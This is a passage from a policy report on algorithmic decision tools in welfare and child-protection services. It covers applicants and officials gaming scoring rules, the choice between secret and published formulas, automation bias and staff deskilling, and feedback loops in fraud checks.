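The best rule is much harder to find when there are many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each set of features has its own price, however the person arrived at it, as with the books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that only have to be better than similar rules. An agency can accept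 these results because it needs a rule that is hard to beat, not the best one possible.

### Improvement and honest learning

Scores can rise after people learn a rule without anyone gaming it. A student who hears that an exam tests algebra, and then studies algebra, raises both her score and her knowledge. A claimant who hears from an advice centre that childcare costs count, and lists hers for the first time, gets a better result because her record is more accurate. In the data, both cases can look just like gaming, and an agency that treats every rise as cheating will punish people for reading the guidance. To tell real improvement from gaming, the agency has to check something that applicants can't easily change, for instance by auditing a random sample of those just past the threshold.

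Premise 4 can become false even when people learn about the system and respond honestly. If past claims with a blank childcare box were often wrong, a model may treat a blank box as a warning sign. Once advice centres tell everybody to fill in the box, the model can no longer use that sign to spot wrong claims.

### Why a pilot sees so little gaming

During a pilot, applicants may not know there is a new rule, and studying it is profitable only if many people use the answer. Suppose it costs an adviser, or a criminal, £50,000 to work out how a system selects claims, and each customer will pay £20. The business needs 2,500 customers to break even. A pilot of 2,000 claims is too small for that, but in a rollout to a million people, one claimant in 400 would be enough.

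Learning also takes time. People compare notes with relatives and colleagues, try something, wait for a decision and try again. A three-month pilot may end before many of them have seen even one decision.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, Colombia's government wanted to direct more of its social spending to the poor. Under a system called SISBEN, municipal staff interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education, income and family. A fixed formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers.

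*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, there was no clear jump in the number of people at the cutoff. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

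A recession in 1999 would not have produced a cliff at exactly 47, though it might have pushed more families below that score. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, show no cliff. Camacho and Conover also counted how many of the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found that it is not inherently more likely to produce scores just under 47.

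The designers had run a pilot survey in 1993, with almost the same questions, in about 20,000 urban households. The distribution of its scores was smooth around 47. No benefits depended on the answers, so nobody had a reason to falsify them. Without benefits at stake, a survey of two million households would have shown the same smooth distribution.

Officials, rather than families, seem to have done much of the cheating. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same place and month. Of these, 97% were below the cutoff, compared with half of people in the 1993 survey. The jump at 47 was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which fits newspaper reports of politicians offering interviews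 in exchange for votes. In most municipalities, the recorded score followed correctly from the recorded answers. Someone had falsified the answers, so an auditor who checked only the software's arithmetic would have found little wrong.

Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had altered scores, in a country of about 40 million. That was about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and acknowledge that some of the three million may have been in real need. If so, the formula had scored those people wrongly, and the cheating helped.

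### Paying people to fool an app

Camacho and Conover had to infer the effect from its timing because Colombia changed what officials knew at about the same time across the country. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) could randomly vary what participants knew. They built a smartphone app that mimicked the loan apps popular in Kenya, which assess borrowers by how they use their phones, and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it.

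In some weeks, participants had no task, and the researchers studied how phone use related to income, intelligence and overall activity. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, such as sending texts at 3 Kenyan shillings each, which showed how easily people could change it. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. For some people the app used a standard machine-learning rule, and for others it used one built to withstand gaming. Separately, some people knew only the prize, while others saw the formula and could move sliders to see what each change would earn.

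The gaming-resistant rule accounts for the measured cost of changing each behaviour. If a rule pays *β* cents for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by *d* units costs ½*cd*² cents, a person gains most when *d* = *β*/*c*. The standard income rule took away 0.395 cents for each text sent, and *c* for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but *c* for calls was 0.591, so the model predicts only about one extra call. The gaming-resistant rule therefore cut the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and kept most of the weight on calls.

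The table gives the typical error in a weekly payment, averaged over the three traits. Payments averaged about $3.

| | Standard rule | Gaming-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on weeks without incentives | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| In use, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| In use, formula revealed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

In a back-test, the standard rule would have come out five cents ahead of the rule designed to resist gaming. After the researchers revealed the standard rule's formula, its error was 23% higher than when the formula was secret. With its formula also revealed, the resistant rule did only 8% worse than the secret standard rule.

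The experiment's twelve measures of phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the results for participants who were shown the formula come from fewer than 500 person-weeks. Each challenge lasted a week, so participants had little time to discover better tricks, though the researchers tried to compensate by discussing with them, when they joined, ways to change each behaviour. With higher stakes and more time, a standard rule might do much worse.

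An agency that retrains its model whenever people adapt may still fail to keep up. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how this can happen, retraining took more than a thousand rounds to approach the best rule. Asking people how they would respond to a payment may be a cheaper way to anticipate gaming. The model in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the study, predicts that using such a survey to estimate how hard it is for people to change their behavior would achieve roughly four-fifths of the improvement for the income rule, but none for the intelligence rule.

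### Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. They had to ask by telephone or in person until July 2018, when DWP began letting them apply online. DWP had expected fraud in less than 1% of advances, worth about £5 million a year, according to UKAuthority.

By September 2018, DWP was detecting a level of fraud it described as small and manageable. The National Audit Office found that by July 2019 there were more than 15,000 suspected cases a month. DWP then began requiring a face-to-face interview before paying an advance, and the monthly number fell to just over 2,000 in December. In 18 months it had identified 97,780 suspected cases, worth between £98 million and £147 million, which is 13 to 20 times what it had expected for a period of that length. Another 50,000 claims awaited investigation, as Johnstone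 (2020) reported in *DWP hit by up to £221m in fraudulent claims for Universal Credit*.

These are suspicions, and the values assume an average advance of £1,000 or £1,500. But the timing is hard to explain unless fraudsters were learning. A three-month pilot would have ended soon after DWP called the problem manageable, nine months before the peak. According to a DWP data protection assessment, fraud rose sharply again when the pandemic stopped the interviews. The original failure involved no machine learning. DWP had made false claims easier to submit, and it added a machine-learning model only later, as one of several new checks.

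### Essays for a machine, and staff who know the rule

Students can also game automated exam marking. Suppose a program marks essays partly on length and rare words, because past scripts with these features tended to get high marks. Students wrote those scripts for human examiners. Once students know that a machine will mark their work, some will pad their essays and insert words they barely understand. Others will write more because they have learned to develop an argument. A test on old scripts includes neither group, and the program can't tell them apart. To find out how many students are padding, an exam board would need examiners to mark a random sample of the new essays.

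Staff often have better opportunities to game a system than the people they serve, as in Colombia, because they handle many cases and enter the data. Björkegren and colleagues cite documented manipulation of report cards on health providers, New York's school-leaving exams and pollution monitoring in China. Ofqual's formula was partly protected against this, because in a large class a teacher could move one student up only by moving another down.

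### When AI writes the application

Language models have made it very cheap to change a written account. Suppose the score in the invented grant scheme depends on a written account of the applicant's needs, and a chatbot cuts the cost of each extra point from £20 to £2. Even someone with a true score of 1 could then reach 50 for £98. All 1,000 applicants would qualify, and no threshold on the 100-point scale could separate them.

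Real agencies have not reported anything so extreme. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found 84 cases in 11 countries in which a public body or a credible observer blamed AI for more numerous or more complicated requests. Nine of the cases were in benefits and social protection, including attempts to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In one German social court case, submissions exceeded 4,000 pages, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. People nearly always used a chatbot to write the text and then submitted it themselves.

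Transport for London has seen more appeals that it suspects AI wrote, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a Welsh council has noticed the same in complaints about its social services.

Most of this evidence consists of officials' impressions, and Schmitz warns that it supports no causal or quantitative conclusions. Some of what they describe is fraud, such as forged medical certificates, but much of it isn't gaming. Local Government Lawyer notes that a chatbot can help someone with a good case who struggles to write a formal letter. Both uses weaken the evidence from an older pilot, because if staff or software learned to treat a detailed, fluent letter as a sign of a serious case, that sign is now much less reliable.

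Some governments have responded with fees, identity checks or limits on the number of requests. These measures make false claims harder to submit, but they also make it harder for honest people to apply, and they most deter people who are poorer or less confident using digital services.

### Should the rule be secret?

Colombia's cliff appeared after officials learned the formula, and the standard rule in Kenya did worst when participants could see it. Both results support keeping the rules secret. DWP uses the same reasoning in its data protection assessment, arguing that details of its anti-fraud work would help criminals learn what data, controls and systems it has. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official transparency record for its later model for advances, DWP withheld the model's architecture, how often it is used, and the quantity and sources of its training data. Trendall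 (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counts 17 redacted fields.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Journalists could identify Amsterdam's low threshold because the city gave them its code and ran their tests on its data. Nobody outside DWP could do that from the redacted record. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework", because the public cannot challenge a redaction in these records as it can a refused freedom of information request.

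The protection that secrecy offers may not last, either. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study documenting that individuals manipulated the new version. A national system also produces far more decisions to learn from than a pilot does, so outsiders may work out rules after rollout that stayed secret during the pilot. DWP lets people reapply after it declines their advance, which is fair to anyone refused by mistake but also gives fraudsters another attempt.

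A fraudster who knows which details raise a score can change them, but can do very little with the number of records in the training data. DWP could publish facts like the number of records, withhold which details raise a score, and show everything to an independent auditor. It could also design the model on the assumption that the rule will leak. In Kenya, the rule designed to resist gaming did slightly better than the standard one even when the researchers kept the formula secret, so an agency could make its rule resistant to gaming and still keep it secret.

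Checks that make false answers harder to give can work even if everyone knows about them. DWP expected its interviews to cost about £5.7 million up to March 2023, far less than the suspected fraud. The fourth version of SISBEN checks people's answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. But honest claimants have to attend the interviews too, and a database can contradict someone who is telling the truth, as HMRC's travel records did in Northern Ireland.

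## How staff use scores, and how their skills fade

Premise 5 is that staff do the same job after rollout as they did in the pilot. In both HMRC's scheme and Amsterdam's, a person had to act on the software's selection before it affected a family, and departments often describe that person as the safeguard against a wrong score. That person can catch a wrong score only by looking closely enough to notice the mistake and knowing enough to decide the case without the score. A pilot can show that its own staff managed this, but not that a busier or less experienced workforce will do so three years later.

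At least five things can change, and they are easy to confuse because each can lead staff to agree with the system more often.

| Change | What happens | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Staff accept an output that other evidence contradicts | Within days or weeks |
| Rational reliance | Staff check less because the system is usually right | Within weeks, as they see it work |
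| Deskilling | Staff lose an ability they once had | Over months or years |
| Never learning the skill | New staff have only ever worked with the system | Over years, as trained staff leave |
| Cuts in experienced staff | Managers replace people who can judge a case unaided | Whenever managers choose, often at rollout |

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias, omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a caseworker misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, she acts on a mistaken flag despite contrary evidence. The paper cites research in which time pressure made people rely too much on a system, so a pilot with a light caseload may understate the problem.

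Relying on a system can be a reasonable choice rather than a bias. Suppose reading a file in full costs £15 of staff time and always catches an error, and a missed error costs £500. If the system is wrong in one case in 50, reading a file prevents an average loss of £10, which is less than the reading costs, so a sensible caseworker would skip it. At one error in ten cases, the average loss prevented rises to £50, and she should read every file. The error rate could rise from one in 50 to one in ten when the system reaches a new region, and a caseworker who has stopped reading files is unlikely to notice.

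The last two changes in the table can reduce an office's skills even if no one forgets anything. If a fifth of the staff leave and are replaced each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, about half the staff will be people who joined after the rollout by the end of year three, and two-thirds by the end of year five. Cuts can have this effect much faster, as when HMRC brought in temporary staff who could not do its payroll check.

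### What call screeners see in Allegheny County

Child welfare screening offers the best evidence on how officials use scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. The county must investigate some reports, including those of physical or sexual abuse, but screeners can use their judgement on most others (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Since August 2016 they have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model trained on the county's records.

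A screener hears the caller's allegation, can look up the family in the county's databases, and sees a score from 1 to 20, but not which facts produced it. In the first version of the tool, some high-scoring reports were also labeled "mandatory screen-in", and she needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. That version predicted whether each child would be removed from home and whether the child would be reported to the hotline again, and it displayed the highest score for any child in the case. A later description from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) mentions only removal. The score estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

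The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which differs from whether the child will be harmed. Officials and a judge decide on a removal, and a child can suffer harm without one. The data show no removal when nobody reports a child's injuries, or when a social worker arranges help and a child who was in real danger stays safely at home. When an agency removes a child by mistake, that case enters the training data as an example of a child in danger. The label also doesn't show whether an investigation would help. A child whose family had a visit last month may have a high risk of removal but little to gain from another visit.

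Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This claim is broader than the label supports, and a screener who believes it has more reason to defer to the score.

### When the scores were wrong

A fault in the first version let researchers study how staff respond to wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros instead of the real values, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data ran from January 2015, before the launch, to December 2017. Excluding cases in which screeners had no discretion or no score left 11,802 reports.

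Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but they chose them differently. Among reports whose corrected score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They still used their own judgment, however. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were as likely to investigate a report that should have carried the label as one that did, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

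Screeners therefore avoided omission errors better than commission errors. Except at the top of the scale, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. More than half of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label still faced an investigation, though what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

Staff could have produced these results without noticing the fault. A screener who weighs the call and the family's records alongside the score will investigate a worrying case even if the score is low. The corrected score is also only a prediction, though a better one, and the agency's later decisions give it some support. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency offered services in more than half of those whose score had been too low, and in 15% of the others.

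Medical experiments are less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, doctors trained in the limits of AI still followed its mistaken advice. One possible reason for the difference is that Allegheny's screeners had heard the caller and could open the records from which the tool had drawn its faulty inputs.

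They also knew how to use those records because they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after the launch would do as well. That question matters more for a national rollout, and nobody appears to have answered it.

### Race, critics and replies

Staff discretion also affects racial disparities in who is investigated. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of Allegheny's screening decisions and interviewed screeners. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the tool alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the finding as workers reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes.

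The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide by itself. A smaller gap also does not prove that staff chose the right families. De-Arteaga and colleagues separately compared investigation rates before and after the launch and found little change. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. But if Cheng and colleagues are right, staff who defer to the tool more over the years would let the gap widen towards 20 points.

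Critics object to the tool itself. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, a 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Critics also say that the tool only predicts what the child welfare system will do, an objection that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services includes as a question in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

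The tool's developers have answered that second objection with hospital data. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, from AUT, the New Zealand university that led the development, reports that children the tool flags are also much more likely to go to hospital with injuries from accidents, abuse or self-harm. This is good evidence that the score measures more than officials' habits. It does not settle the complaint about disabled or Black families, because a score can track harm in general and still overstate the risk for one group.

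The county also points to an ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it improved accuracy. But accuracy is hard to define here. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), written for the county, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what officials and callers do, so they cannot resolve the doubts of critics who distrust those decisions.

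In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use, and the county has advised other places that are considering one.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A similar tool, from some of the same developers, has had a much stronger test. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first came up. For one group, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. For the other, it could see no score. Households stayed in their group if someone reported them again.

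Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the model's developers had not had. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team could see the score (*p* = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but that result alone narrowly missed the threshold (*p* = 0.068).

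Teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have made better choices about whom to investigate at every level of risk. The model used the family's history but not the current allegation, and the teams' meeting notes suggest that having the score let them pay more attention to what had changed in the family. The benefit therefore depended on staff having their own judgement to combine with the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than staff who had access to it.

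The evidence has weak points. The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them, and a simple count of distinct visits gives a *p*-value of 0.100. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children far less often than teams without it, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children. An earlier draft put the fall in injuries at 29%, and earlier versions reported a highly significant reduction in gaps in harm between groups. After the researchers corrected a software error, the estimates still pointed to smaller gaps, but chance could explain them.

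The trial's most important feature for premise 5 is that about half the families had no score, which the researchers needed for statistical reasons. As a result, every team kept practising the old method for 17 months. Staff had also worked through examples beforehand that taught them not to decide by the score alone. When the trial ended, the score became available for every family, so staff no longer had a regular flow of cases without one. The trial is good evidence of what trained and practised staff can do with a score, but it cannot show how the same office will decide after five years of seeing scores every day.

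### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The most discussed evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%,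 a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A random schedule determined which days had AI, but the drop in the doctors' performance comes from comparing two periods, not two randomised groups. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a comparison can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or long-term trends. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of relying on AI, nevertheless presents the study as showing that exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability.

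Much else changed between the two periods in this case. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, 74% more than in the first. Hurried doctors may miss more, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, though adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their initial rates were partly luck.

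*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published objections and adds that other measures did not fall significantly, which it argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is only partly persuasive. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed level, but the total number of adenomas fell by a fifth, and the study was too small to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

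Even if the software caused the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. A department would need to know whether skill or attention had declined, because attention might come back as soon as staff know they are working without AI, while a lost skill would take retraining.

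Two other studies did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
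|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software had not helped those doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

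*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. From 2021 to 2023, adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. But doctors may have improved with experience over those three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

The Polish figures also show how a loss of skill or attention could mislead an evaluator. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. A trial in those months would have shown a gain of 2.9 percentage points from the software, although both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before. If using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, some of that apparent gain would come from their decline in the examinations without AI.

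The same doubt applies to the Colorado trial, because the same staff judged families with and without a score. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in the first three quarters of their sample, which suggests that unaided decisions were not getting steadily worse. They found no benefit in the last quarter, but those children had little follow-up time in which a hospital visit could occur.

### Learners, language models and caseworkers

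Research on language models is mostly about people who are learning something, so it applies more to new recruits than to experienced staff. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and randomly assigned 191 of them an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. After the assistant was removed, that group did worse than people who had practised alone, and gave up more easily. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, especially if they had used it passively, and they were not significantly faster.

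Whether AI help weakens people's skills seems to depend on how they use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of secondary-school mathematics in which pupils with unrestricted AI did better while practising but worse afterwards without it. A tutor-like version that guided pupils through the problem largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a 2024 study that found no later loss, and notes that none of this work establishes a lasting loss.

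There is almost no direct evidence from public services on whether staff lose skill by working with scores. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. The trial did not test how well they answered without the chatbot afterwards. There appears to be no published study of how well benefits officers or child welfare screeners judge cases without a score after years of using one. The claim that their skills fade is an inference from medicine and from short experiments with learners.

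Findings about doctors could overstate or understate how much skill caseworkers lose. A doctor can learn from a laboratory within days whether a growth was an adenoma, but a screener who closes a case may never find out whether she was right. Caseworkers may therefore have less skill to lose than doctors, or they may find it harder to notice that they are losing it.

### Why pilot staff are different

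Staff who volunteer for a pilot are probably curious about the tool and may be unusually willing to question it. Trainers explain its limits to them, and they can phone its developers. They also know that evaluators will look at their decisions, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. Colorado's teams were trained and knew about the trial, and experienced reviewers helped caseworkers in Florida's Rapid Safety Feedback program.

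A national rollout also reaches people who never wanted the tool, and some of them will make the opposite mistake of trusting it too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that it may be one reason experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from the software. A pilot with volunteers could therefore overstate both how well staff catch the system's errors and how much they benefit when it is right.

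Pilot staff catch errors partly because they have practice in the old method, an advantage no rollout can keep for long without effort. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and 2% of them are wrong. If staff nationally caught 80% of the errors, as pilot staff do, 4,000 would remain. Three years later, half the staff have never worked without the system and catch only 40%. The other half still catch 80%, so the overall share falls to 60% and 8,000 errors remain. Uncorrected errors have doubled, although the software is the same and the pilot's figures were correct.

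### Does it matter if the skill is lost?

A department could let a skill go if the tool that replaces it is reliable and always available, just as few offices keep their clerks in practice at long division in case the calculators fail. If a better model got only 0.3% of those million decisions wrong, staff could miss all 3,000 errors and there would still be fewer than the 4,000 that skilled staff would have missed with the old model.

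Patients may also be better off with a doctor who depends on AI than with one who works without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. An editorial accompanying the study warned that the software could hide trainees' lack of skill until they have to work without it.

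Outages test this argument, and they are not rare. In Colorado, a temporary fault hid the score for 11% of the children whose teams should have seen it. Those children fared about as well as the ones in the group without scores, because the teams could still decide in the old way. How much skill an office needs in reserve depends on how long its cases can wait. A routine benefit review can usually wait until the software is running again, but a report that a child is in danger can't. A tool that keeps running while it is wrong, as Allegheny's did, is worse than an outage because nobody knows to switch to the old method.

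Staff still have to judge unusual cases themselves, even when the tool works perfectly. In Allegheny, 7.5% of reports had no score because the county held too little information. In Colorado, a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could receive a low score because the model did not include the allegation. Staff had to recognise that the law required an investigation. A newer model that could read the caller's words might solve much of that problem, but staff would still have to judge the cases least like its training data, which are probably also the hardest to judge without practice.

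A parent or claimant who appeals a decision needs a reviewer who can make a fresh one. If the reviewer can only confirm that the software ran correctly, a wrong score will stand. Few decisions go to appeal, so a small team of specialists might be enough. But those specialists used to learn their judgement in ordinary casework. If staff can no longer learn it there, a department will have to set aside some cases for them to decide without the score, and accept that those cases will take longer.

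## When the system shapes its own data

Deciding some cases without a score keeps staff in practice. Those cases are also valuable as data, because the system had no part in choosing them. Premise 6 is that a system's outputs do not alter the data on which engineers later train it or officials later judge it. In fraud detection this is usually false. The system chooses which claims staff check, the checks produce the labels, and engineers retrain the system on those labels. This feedback loop can also arise without machine learning, as when a manager uses a spreadsheet to send investigators to the towns where they found the most fraud last year.

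### Outcomes for checked cases only

A benefits office learns whether a claim was incorrect only if somebody checks it, so its records have selective labels, as Amsterdam's did. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have fled only if the judge releases him. The benefits office has the opposite gap, because the people it doesn't check are the ones it trusts.

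Suppose an office serves two groups of equal size, A and B, and 10% of claims in each are incorrect. For historical reasons, it makes 600 of its 1,000 yearly checks on A and 400 on B, choosing claims at random within each group. It finds 60 errors in A and 40 in B and uses these results to plan the next year.

| Rule for the next year's checks | Checks on A and B | Errors found in A and B |
|---|---|---|
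| Divide them in proportion to errors found | 600 and 400 | 60 and 40 |
| Send them all to the group with more errors found | 1,000 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Choose 200 at random from all claims (these 200 only) | about 100 and 100 | about 10 and 10 |

Under the first rule, the split stays the same on average, because the 60:40 ratio of errors found only reproduces the 60:40 ratio of checks. Under the second, B disappears from the records, so a new analyst would see 100 errors from A and none from B, and might not think to ask whether anyone had checked B.

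The random audit in the third row shows that the groups are similar and that the errors don't all come from A. It is too small to prove that the groups are identical, since ten errors in 100 checks is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

An analyst could have avoided the mistake in the first year by dividing the number of errors by the number of checks, which gives 10% for both groups. That works only because the office chose claims at random within each group. If staff check the most suspicious claims in each group, the resulting rates reflect how good their suspicions were and are a poor guide to how common errors are among the unchecked claims.

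### When a loop runs away

Now suppose the true error rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 12% in B, and the office still divides its 1,000 checks in proportion to errors found. The ratio of A's checks to B's shrinks by a sixth every year. A's checks fall from 600 to 556 in the next year, to 195 after ten years and to 38 after twenty. The loop corrects the original bias against A within three years, but checks keep shifting to B until it gets nearly all of them. If the office had divided its checks in proportion to the true error rates, A would have 455.

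Ensign and colleagues (2018) analysed the same mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood it represents. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. *λ*ᴀ and *λ*ʙ are the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in each neighbourhood.

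If the two chances are equal, each neighbourhood's share of the balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. Urns that start with six balls for A and four for B end with 60% for A on average, and 95% of them end between about 30% and 86%. If *λ*ᴀ is even slightly larger than *λ*ʙ, A's share is certain to approach 100%, though this may take a very long time if the difference is tiny. The loop therefore runs away whenever the two chances differ and patrols are the only source of data.

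Crimes that residents report also add balls, wherever the police are. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway effect but do not remove it. Their remedy is to count only some of the crimes that police discover. A crime discovered in A adds a ball with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and a crime discovered in B adds one with a probability equal to A's share. If A has 90% of the balls, one in ten discoveries in A and nine in ten in B are counted. This cancels A's advantage in patrols, and the shares settle in the ratio of *λ*ᴀ to *λ*ʙ.

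A fraud manager who wants only to maximise the errors found this year is right to send every check to group B, where the error rate is 12% and each check finds more. But the people in B, 88% of whom made correct claims, then bear the whole burden of checking, and the manager would have no way of knowing if the error rate in group A later doubled.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, the police change which crimes they see but not how many people commit them. In practice, people may misreport less when they expect a check, so a prediction can change the behavior it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a general theory of this effect.

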